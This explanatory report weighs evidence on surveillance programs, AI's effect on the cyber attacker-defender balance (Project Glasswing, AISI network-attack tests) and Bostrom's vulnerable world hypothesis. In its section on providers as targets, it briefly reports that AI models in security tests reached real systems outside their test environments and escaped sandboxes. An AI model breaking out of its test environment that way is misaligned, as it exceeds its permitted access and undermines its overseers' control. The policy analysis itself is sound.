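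David Anderson's small, security-cleared team questioned intelligence officers and studied about 60 cases, along with internal documents. They also asked whether other methods would have worked, and usually found that these would have been slower, riskier or more intrusive. Anderson concluded that there was a proven operational case for three of the powers, and a distinct but not yet proven case for bulk hacking, which the agencies hadn't yet used. He wasn't asked whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

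One of the powers David Anderson supported, the bulk collection of phone records, resembles the American program that PCLOB had wanted to end two years earlier. British agencies may have used the records better, but the two reviews also judged benefits differently. Anderson counted it as a benefit when an agency got an answer faster, while PCLOB looked for cases that would have ended differently without the program.

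### Cameras and crime

Researchers can measure the effects of surveillance better when it targets common events. Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues combined 76 evaluations of security cameras in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019). Crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The reduction was largest in car parks, at about 37%, and the cameras had no significant effect on violent crime.

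This is evidence of deterrence, or at least of displacement to places nobody studied. Evaluators could detect the effect because a town has thousands of crimes a year. A 13% fall from 10,000 crimes means 1,300 fewer crimes, far more than random variation would produce.

Attacks are too rare to measure a surveillance program's effect by comparing attack counts before and after it starts. Suppose a country has four serious attacks a year and a new program would prevent one a year. The comparison would need about 27 years of data on each side to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result.

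### Surveillance and protest in China

Protests are also common enough to study. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and their areas then had fewer protests than others when the weather was good for protesting. Comparing places by weather helps separate the technology's effect from local politics.

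This is some of the strongest evidence that large-scale AI surveillance changes behavior, but it measures a government's control over its population. Fewer protests don't mean that people were safer from crime or terrorism, and the technology was itself a threat to people with a grievance. A surveillance system can therefore do what the government wants and still leave the public worse off.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

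Agencies keep most of their successes secret because describing them can teach adversaries how to avoid detection. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that he understood the need to release examples but was frustrated that they showed adversaries what the agency could do. Secrecy can also hide failures, and outsiders can't tell how many successes or failures they are missing. The program's contribution to Moalin's case looked smaller after judges read the classified file, but the file on another case might make the program look better.

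Deterrence leaves even less evidence. If plotters give up because they expect the NSA to read their messages, no case file records it. If they switch to couriers, the agency can no longer intercept their messages and may conclude that the threat has fallen. A program with no arrests to report could be deterring every plot or doing nothing.

The agencies also choose the examples, and they want to keep their powers. They supplied the list of 54 plots and much of the 2026 evidence. The best check has been review by outsiders with access to the files. These reviewers have reached both favorable and unfavorable conclusions, which suggests that access doesn't simply turn them into supporters.

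Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Intelligence is useful if it adds something to an investigation, and decisive if the investigation would have failed without it. The phone records were sometimes useful, which is why they were on the list of 54, but the board couldn't find a case where they were decisive against a threat to the United States. The share of the President's Daily Brief that uses Section 702 measures usefulness. A program that is never decisive could still be worthwhile if it saves investigators enough time, though that is a weaker reason to collect millions of people's messages than preventing attacks.

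An agency could measure the difference a surveillance program makes by having a second team work through closed cases without the program's data. The agency could then count how many cases the team still solved and compare how long they took.

The legal status of Section 702 has raised the same question in practice. The law expired automatically on June 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection continues under a one-year court approval, which the Brennan Center calculates will end on March 17, 2027 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

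In November, leading Democrats on intelligence joined the push to renew the law before the new Congress takes office (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*), but by November 18 negotiators hadn't decided whether to include it.

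Just before the law expired, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to have the agencies identify which targets they might lose and how else they could collect intelligence on them. A full answer would show how much of the program's intelligence the agencies couldn't get any other way, but it would probably stay classified.

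## Does AI favor attackers or defenders, and does it reward centralization?

Attackers and defenders both use AI to search software for flaws, so the same advance can help either side. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is a separate question from whether it helps large, central defenders more than small ones. For example, AI might make big software companies safer while making a small hospital with old equipment easier to attack.

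Lohn (2025) lists advantages for each side in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Defenders shape their own networks and can watch what happens on them. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need only one success. AI mainly changes speed, so the balance depends heavily on which steps it makes faster.

### The race to fix a flaw

After someone discovers a software flaw, defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. They must confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a fix, and every organization that uses the software has to install it. An attacker only has to write a program that exploits the flaw. An attacker who didn't find the flaw can wait for the fix, compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed, and attack organizations that haven't updated.

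The table shows how much AI has sped up each step, using figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Healey's *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026). In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws.

| Step | Has AI sped it up? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
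| Finding the flaw | Greatly | Several organizations in Glasswing found flaws more than ten times as fast |
| Confirming and reporting it | Partly | Experts had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model rated serious |
| Writing a fix | Partly | A serious flaw takes about two weeks on average |
| Testing the fix | Little | A bad fix can take down the system it was meant to protect |
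| Installing it everywhere | Little | Organizations take 243 days on average |
| Writing an attack | Greatly | Mythos Preview built eight attacks from known flaws within hours, for under $20,000 |

Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, reports that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first confirmed use by attackers has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years. Five years ago, an organization that took 243 days to install a fix would have finished about two months before the first attack, but now it would be exposed for almost that entire time.

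That comparison overstates the danger for most organizations. Three hours is the time to the first attack anywhere, and few organizations are among the first targets. Attackers also ignore most flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used only two of them.

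### Unfixed flaws pile up

By May 2026 Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to developers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. The developers had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected more fixes soon because developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

The backlog then grew. In early November, VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Later in November, Anthropic gave a better figure of 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

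These counts cover different sets of flaws, so the share with a confirmed fix could be anywhere from under 1% to about 12%. Both figures are probably too low, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some of the findings didn't need fixing. Developers can now sign up to receive reports from Anthropic that no person has reviewed (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, according to VulnCheck.

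Companies that own their code have moved much faster. Customers of an Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but not how serious they were.

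One organization can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to every user, as Mozilla does, without waiting for volunteers or customers' technicians. This supports centralizing updates more than centralizing data. But a bad update also reaches every user at once, as CrowdStrike's did, and hurried patching has already caused outages.

### More testing can help attackers first

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarizes a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. When attackers and defenders both invest little in searching for software flaws, extra investment by both tends to help the attacker, but when both already invest a lot, extra investment tends to help the defender. This is because software contains a limited number of flaws, and the defender can eventually find nearly all of them.

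Anderson's counting example, with its million flaws that each take a billion hours of testing to find, can be extended to show this. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's testing by k. If the attacker tests for A hours a year and the defender for D hours, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the number of flaws open to the attacker at the end of the year is about

1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−kA/10⁹)) × e^(−kD/10⁹)

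The first two terms give the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the last gives the share of those flaws the defender has missed. The table uses assumed testing times of 1,000 hours for the attacker, ten million for a large defender and 100,000 for a small one.

| AI speedup for everyone (k) | Flaws open to an attacker on the large defender | Flaws open to an attacker on the small defender |
|---|---|---|
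| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 37 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | about 900 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | about 3,700 |

The large defender is worst off at a speedup of about a hundred, and by a thousand the attacker has almost nothing left. The small defender doesn't start to do better until the speedup passes about ten thousand. A hundred small defenders who used the same software and shared their findings would do as well as the large one. So AI makes pooling findings more valuable, with or without a central operator.

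The argument's weak point is its assumption that defenders fix everything they find. If the large defender fixed only 12% of its findings, a thousandfold speedup would leave about 880 flaws open, not 0.05. Software also keeps changing. According to Murphy and Stone, Lohn expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend". Each new product brings new flaws.

### Giving defenders a head start

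The same formula shows the value of giving a strong model to defenders first. If AI makes both sides a hundred times faster, the attacker has 37 usable flaws in the large defender's software. If only the defender gets the speedup, the number falls to about 0.4, and if only the attacker gets it, the number rises to 99.

Under a strategy policy researchers call differential access, a developer would release weak models openly, give stronger ones to vetted users, and restrict the most dangerous ones to a few trusted defenders. It would choose those defenders by how safely they could use the model and how many people depend on them.

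Glasswing began with fairly strict limits on access. Its 12 founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity*, and Anthropic promised $100 million in free use of its models. A week later, OpenAI gave thousands of verified defenders a model adapted for security work. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such models to the public.

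Anthropic loosened the limits within months. It publicly released Fable 5, which has similar abilities but passes some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, according to TechInformed. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reports that by October the company had merged its programs for defenders into three levels of access. Glasswing's verified total had reached at least 129,000 flaws by then, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026).

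Choosing a few large partners makes sense because their fixes reach billions of people, but it also strengthens companies that were already dominant. CrowdStrike, for instance, got early access that many smaller security firms didn't. Finding a flaw early helps customers only if they install the fix before attackers learn of the flaw, so a head start for software companies does less for organizations that take 243 days to install fixes.

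A head start also lasts only as long as attackers lack a comparable model. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have such models, and one company's restrictions don't bind the others. TechInformed describes a test of attacks against websites in which six of eight leading models almost never refused.

### Attacks in late 2026

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, in a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the results better indicate what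 someone could do with a stolen copy than what a customer could do with the public version.

Real attackers have mostly used simpler methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September attacks had not risen to match the record number of fixes software makers were releasing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, even though Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

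Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarizes its findings. The attackers use software designed to test organizations' defenses, which lets AI agents carry out break-ins. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

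None of the weaknesses the attackers used was new. An agent can take just minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that people might have overlooked for years, and it costs little to keep trying. But the agents are noisy and so easy to detect, and the NCSC thinks standard precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks it has seen. The rise therefore seems to come mainly from old, neglected weaknesses rather than the new flaws that models like Mythos find.

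Companies in Japan reported fewer than 200 breaches a month to the privacy regulator from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). They reported 303 in September and then 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times September's daily rate. The breaches since April exposed 260 million records, roughly twice Japan's population. That total counts many people more than once, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). It also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

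Nippon.com reports that experts think AI helped with many of these breaches, but it gives no count. The Japanese language used to make companies harder for foreign hackers to target, and AI may have removed that protection (News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*). Reports can outnumber attacks, because several companies may report the same break-in at a shared cloud provider.

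Shared providers have become more common targets. In Japan, breaches at outsourced services, such as companies that send email for other businesses, stayed below 10 a month until the summer and reached 52 in November, according to Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). That was about a fifth of the 237 breaches that a private research firm counted that month. One of that month's breaches, an attack on a service run by the company Plaid, affected about 2,200 companies.

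### Organizations that weren't worth attacking

Murphy and Stone expect the worst effects in what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software and have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Businesses without such a policy often escaped harm because skilled criminals were scarce and preferred richer targets. AI lowers the cost of each attack, so criminals can profit from victims they used to ignore.

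This changes the comparison between separate and merged data stores. In the earlier example, thieves ignored a hundred separate stores because each held $1 million of data and cost $2 million to breach, but they could take all the data from a merged store for $20 million. If AI cuts the cost of every attack by 90%, a thief would make $98 million from the merged store and $80 million from breaching all the separate ones. The merged store is still the better target, but the small stores are now profitable to breach too.

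Murphy and Stone think organizations will spend more on defense, but probably only after attacks have done substantial damage. One alternative is to pay a large provider for protection, as many companies already do with email. This solves only part of the problem, since companies that use Google's infrastructure, for example, often run their own software on top of it.

Healey expects AI to return security to the early 2000s, when worms like Slammer spread through flaws that nearly every computer shared. In calmer periods, attackers relied more on deception and stayed hidden in a chosen network for months. Healey predicts years of widespread attacks on unpatched software, after which most flaws might be found and fixed. The NCSC's report supports the prediction of widespread attacks, but it describes break-ins at separate organizations that neglected basic precautions, not worms.

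In the meantime, Healey expects AI to help two groups of defenders most. One is the "security one percent", organizations with enough money and skill to use AI themselves. The other would be protected by an "AI-cyberdefense umbrella" that a few big AI companies and platforms provide. Healey considers the umbrella's success speculative. It wouldn't cover most factory equipment, medical devices or home routers, and most countries would have to rely on American or Chinese companies for it.

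### Why defenders can't automate as freely

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt has little consequence. A defender often can't tell whether an action has made the network safer, and a mistake can shut down the business. According to Martin's September article, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

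Local knowledge limits how much a distant provider can take over. The provider can find a flaw in a hospital's software, but the hospital's staff are more likely to know that a particular update will disconnect the laboratory. Chismon suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A central AI defender has the greatest reach, so its actions need to be especially easy to undo. Thailand's account freezes also had wide reach, but banks could reverse them.

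Britain is nevertheless planning a central system. GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, has drawn up a national defense that uses AI agents to find and repair weaknesses, according to Computer Weekly. It would protect government networks and essential services. Chismon says making such agents safe to act on their own is still unsolved.

### The provider as a target

If many organizations rely on one company's model for defense, attackers gain more by stealing it. Anyone who obtained the model file could run it without the company's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. Attackers can also misuse a model without stealing it. The NCSC reports that some already buy access from illegal resellers, and the thieves who robbed Binance used one of Binance's own AI tools.

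The provider may also hold a list of flaws that nobody has fixed. VulnCheck found that 7,349 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings were public, leaving about 30,600 that weren't. Some of those are duplicates or mistakes, and developers may have fixed others. Even so, anyone who stole the details would have something like the NSA's stockpile, though probably without a working attack for each flaw. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten the normal wait before publishing serious flaws to 30 days, according to EconoTimes. That would shrink the secret list but give slow developers less time to fix their software.

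A provider can also become unavailable. Healey describes how the US government briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an unprecedented step. Any organization that depended only on those models for defense would have lost that protection without an attack. A foreign hospital or bank would have had no say in the decision.

The models themselves can also cause breaches. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin's September article. Compared with earlier versions, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws and escaped its test environment less often (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A central defender that gives such a model access to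 thousands of networks needs to limit what the model can do in each one.

### Open models for both sides

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this dependence. A bank could run one on its own computers without sending its records to a provider or risking a sudden loss of access. Anthropic acknowledges that many widely available models already find many flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones. Open models should also be good enough to look for the neglected weaknesses behind the autumn's attacks, since attackers use cheap open models to find those weaknesses.

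The disadvantage of open models is that nobody can withdraw them from criminals or see what criminals ask them to do. Restricting the strongest models therefore does little to stop attacks that an open model can already carry out. It mainly helps against attacks that need the strongest models, like AISI's hardest test, and only until open models catch up.

Open models don't make small defenders equal to large ones either. In the table above, everyone has the same AI, and the small defender still does far worse because it can afford less testing. Someone also has to install the fixes, whichever model finds the flaw. An organization with enough staff may do well to use a provider's stronger model and keep an open one ready. If the provider's model were shut down, the organization would find fewer flaws but could keep looking for them.

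## Would worldwide surveillance reduce the risk of global catastrophe?

Criminals can use openly available AI models to attack thousands of organizations, but most of those organizations recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if a technology that could kill billions of people became as easy to get as these models. In response, he sketched a system that would watch everyone in the world all the time, a far more comprehensive data-driven defense than any government runs.

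### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and gray ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's formal hypothesis that, if technology continues to develop, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semianarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom calls the few who would destroy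 civilization even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual".

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok quotes a definition of devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

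Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), ask readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at the kitchen sink from glass, metal and a battery. They apply the same reasoning to a biological technology so powerful that one malicious use could start a pandemic that kills billions.

They also describe dangers that come from states or whole populations, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever country strikes first, or much faster global warming. Watching individuals would do little to prevent a first strike. Preventing one would require an agreement between states or a power above them. The case for surveillance therefore rests mainly on technologies that let a few people do enormous harm.

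### Why stopping most attacks isn't enough

Suppose 100 people a year try to use such a technology, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. At least one will almost certainly succeed in the first year. Halving the number of attackers would lower the chance of at least one success only to 99.5%, which is why Bostrom and van der Merwe think that halving the apocalyptic residual would barely help.

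A defense that stopped 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would still leave a 9.5% chance of catastrophe each year, and 63% over a decade. To keep the chance below 1% for a century, the defense would have to stop 99.999% of them. A bank that stops 99% of fraud cuts its losses by 99%, but the average number of successful attacks hardly matters when the first one does most of the damage.

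Preventing global catastrophe is the strongest argument for comprehensive surveillance, but it depends on how many people would try to cause one and how easily they could succeed. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Overcoming Bias, 2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive and said he had seen no data series that showed such a trend. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It later killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Aum shows that some people do want to cause a catastrophe, but that it is hard to do.

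### The high-tech panopticon

In Bostrom's sketch, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers interpret the video and sound in real time and pass suspicious feeds to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send police or a drone. People may remove their tags only in places that have enough sensors. Software could hide faces and names unless an investigation needed them, and AI tools and human supervisors would watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how rulers might use the system.

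Brown's *How to Protect Humanity From the Invention That Inadvertently Kills Us All* (2019) reports Bostrom's estimate that the system would cost about $140 per person, or less than 1% of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to $1.1 trillion, which was about 0.8% of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries, or 1.2% at market exchange rates. Either way, this is less than the world spends on its armed forces.

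It is harder to say whether the price could fall that far. Sandberg (2012), in *The NSA's new data center*, calculated that governments could afford to store round-the-clock video of all their citizens from around 2020. Sandberg assumed that each person's video would take up 10 terabytes a year and that storage prices would keep falling tenfold every four years. On that trend, storing a year of one person's video would have cost about $2 in 2020, but at actual hard-drive prices it cost about $200. Bostrom's system might need much less storage, though, because computers would interpret the feeds live.

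Bostrom told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, 2019). The paper argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom treats this as a reason for both, though other considerations may outweigh it. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay quotes Bostrom as saying that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

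Bostrom and van der Merwe also do not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms. But they go beyond a neutral thought experiment at the end, where they urge people with influence over policing or world governance to consider that fundamental changes might be the only way to stabilize civilization.

### One world system or many national ones

Bostrom and van der Merwe argue that in the pandemic example, the world couldn't accept even one state without near-perfect surveillance. A plotter could otherwise move to the country with the weakest surveillance. Their remedy is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation. They acknowledge that a singleton could create "a world order with a single point of failure".

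Suppose 195 countries each ran their own surveillance system, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of a lapse long enough for someone to carry out an attack. The chance that at least one country lapsed in a given year would be about 86%. A single world system with the same reliability would lapse in only 1% of years.

Merging data stores raises the tail loss, because a thief who breaks into one of a hundred separate stores gets only a hundredth of the records. Separate surveillance systems don't limit the damage from a pandemic in this way, because an attacker who evades one of them can start an outbreak that kills people worldwide. For this kind of threat, a single center can lower both the average loss and the tail loss.

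### What the center itself could do wrong

Brewer (2022) argues the opposite in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*. Brewer assumes at first that good people run the surveillance system, that it works very well, and that the whole world has democratically agreed to it. Even then, Brewer argues, relying on one defense would be unnecessarily risky. Brewer prefers several overlapping defenses, as in Reason's Swiss cheese model.

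Brewer argues that surveillance that seemed very effective would give a false sense of security. Governments would be less likely to build other defenses or prepare for a catastrophe that the system was supposed to prevent, so an attack that got through would do more damage. Brewer also thinks that constant observation would discourage original thinking and eccentricity, though few people would consider that a strong objection if surveillance could prevent a billion deaths.

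Surveillance might also attract the people it was meant to stop. Brewer expects that if it closed off other ways of causing mass harm, malicious people would seek posts inside the system. With one officer per thousand people, the world would need about 8 million officers. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about eight officers would belong to it even if its members were no more likely than anyone else to take the job.

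Assigning alerts at random would contain most of this danger, because only one alert in a million would go to one of those eight. If a thousand times as many infiltrators had got in, two randomly chosen officers could be required to check each alert, and the chance that both were infiltrators would again be one in a million. Neither safeguard helps against someone who controls the software that assigns the alerts. That person could hide any attack, much as the intruders in Vodafone's network hid their wiretaps.

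Using AI in place of officers would reduce the number of insiders, but Brewer notes that attackers can often fool image-recognition systems. If one model interpreted every feed, a plotter who found a way to fool it could use the same method anywhere in the world.

### The risk of lasting tyranny

Even a system that never missed a plotter could be a disaster if its operators used it to stay in power. Brewer sees this as the main problem with worldwide surveillance. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom gave a global totalitarian surveillance regime that nobody could ever overthrow as an example of existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the danger that a response to such risks does more harm than good.

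Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone this century invents a technology that only surveillance could contain, and that surveillance would contain it nine times in ten. Surveillance would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points. If permanent tyranny were equally bad, surveillance would be worth having only if it had less than a 4.5% chance of causing permanent tyranny. If the chance of the invention is 0.5%, that limit falls to 0.45%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of the invention or of the tyranny. Permanent tyranny might also be worse than a catastrophe that barely met Bostrom's threshold, because the survivors of that catastrophe could rebuild.

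Bostrom and van der Merwe doubt that governments could avoid this gamble by waiting until the danger is clear. A blogger could explain how to cause mass destruction with a new technique two days after researchers publish it, whereas a global surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could instead build the capacity early and leave most of it unused, which they call "turnkey totalitarianism". They concede that this is risky even if the rest is never used. People would have to accept some risk of tyranny before anyone knew whether the dangerous technology existed.

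Tabarrok argues that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world state would have to suppress its opponents to stay in power and do its job. Tabarrok thinks at least 15% of people would strongly resist it, in which case killing them would count as devastation. That number is a guess, and a world state might prevent wars between countries that would also kill many people. But there is some evidence for the worry that surveillance protects rulers, because facial recognition has already helped local governments in China reduce protest.

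Separate national systems are safer against tyranny than one world system. A tyrant who captured one of 195 national systems would rule one country, and people elsewhere could shelter its refugees or help its opposition, but if a tyrant captured a world system, nobody would be outside it to help.

Bostrom and van der Merwe suggest "structured transparency", in which the system works only with permission from several independent parties and gives decision-makers only the information they need. Requiring more approvals makes the system harder to abuse but more likely to fail to act. If all five keyholders must approve, and each is unavailable 1% of the time, the system fails to act almost 5% of the time. If any three of the five are enough, it almost never fails to act, but a tyrant needs to control only three keyholders.

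Nielsen calls the panopticon an extreme solution, but he thinks researchers should try to design "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty as well as safety. He expects that obvious improvements remain untried because existing programs have had little outside oversight or competition. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the NSA seem to have done, given how much they know about people. However, a good record over a few decades is weak evidence about a rare disaster, and Nielsen hasn't yet worked out what provably beneficial surveillance would look like.

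### Fewer attackers, or fewer dangerous inventions

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates some of the people who would want to destroy civilization. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance radicalizes people, and their radicalization then seems to justify more surveillance. He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's rather than criticisms.

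The evidence that surveillance would create more attackers is thin, since the main example is fictional. The importance of this effect depends on how well the surveillance works. A system that stopped 99% of attacks would do more harm than good only if it increased the number of attackers more than a hundredfold. If it stopped only half of them, more than doubling the number would be enough.

Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that governments can recognize and avoid dangerous lines of research. He compares this to a mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part if he has a rough map of how the parts fit together. But a map that marked the black balls would be extremely valuable to anyone looking for one. It would resemble the NSA's stockpile of software flaws, and its owner would have to guard it at least as well.

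Tabarrok would rather speed up technology, because many dangerous inventions have antidotes. Better vaccines and protective equipment would blunt a biological attack without surveillance of the attacker. Faster progress would shorten the time between a danger and its antidote, but this works only if people survive the interval. Even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to develop, test and authorize.

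### Watching the bottleneck instead of the people

Governments don't need to watch everyone if a dangerous technology depends on something rare. Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. But nuclear weapons are hard to build, mainly because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to get, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of sites and materials. The kitchen-sink bomb is frightening because it doesn't depend on rare materials.

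Biotechnology may have an alternative to worldwide surveillance, at least for now. Bostrom and van der Merwe suggest starting with partial measures, such as verification powers for the Biological Weapons Convention, licenses for some equipment, and better protection for whistleblowers. They would also let only a few closely monitored providers operate DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic material to order.

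Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already check their customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. This screening has been voluntary in most countries, and tests have found gaps in it. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, a Microsoft team found that screening software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

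Screening DNA orders also has a weakest link. If companies with 80% of the market screen perfectly, an attacker who knows this can order from the other 20%. Closing that gap requires laws in many countries, but they would apply to a limited number of companies rather than 8 billion people, and a tyrant couldn't do much with a list of DNA orders.

Screening does nothing about a danger that doesn't pass through the bottleneck. Bostrom and van der Merwe warn that such partial measures cover only some scenarios and may protect only temporarily. If small laboratories can eventually make long stretches of DNA on their own machines, governments will have to monitor the machines or their suppliers.

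### When surveillance crowds out other safeguards

Brewer acknowledges that governments could keep other safeguards alongside surveillance, but doubts that they would. The table shows how much keeping them matters. Suppose the existing safeguards miss 1% of attacks, and officials expect surveillance to miss 1% too, though it may really miss 10%. Suppose also that the misses are independent.

| Other safeguards after surveillance begins | Attacks that get through if surveillance misses 1% | If it misses 10% |
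|---|---|---|
| Kept up, and still let through 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Neglected, and let through 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Abandoned | 1% | 10% |

Suppose 1% of attacks get through without surveillance. If governments keep up their other safeguards, adding surveillance always reduces that share, so the objection that it creates a single point of failure doesn't hold. The objection does hold if governments neglect the other safeguards and surveillance works worse than expected. For example, if surveillance misses 10% of attacks, it has no net benefit once the other safeguards let through 10% of attacks, ten times as many as before.

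Bostrom's argument makes neglecting other safeguards more dangerous. In the example with 100 attackers a year, the defenses had to stop 99.999% of attacks, so no more than 0.001% could get through. Even the best case in the table lets through ten times that share. Surveillance alone lets through a thousand times that share when it works as well as officials expect. A technology dangerous enough to justify worldwide surveillance would therefore need the other safeguards as well.

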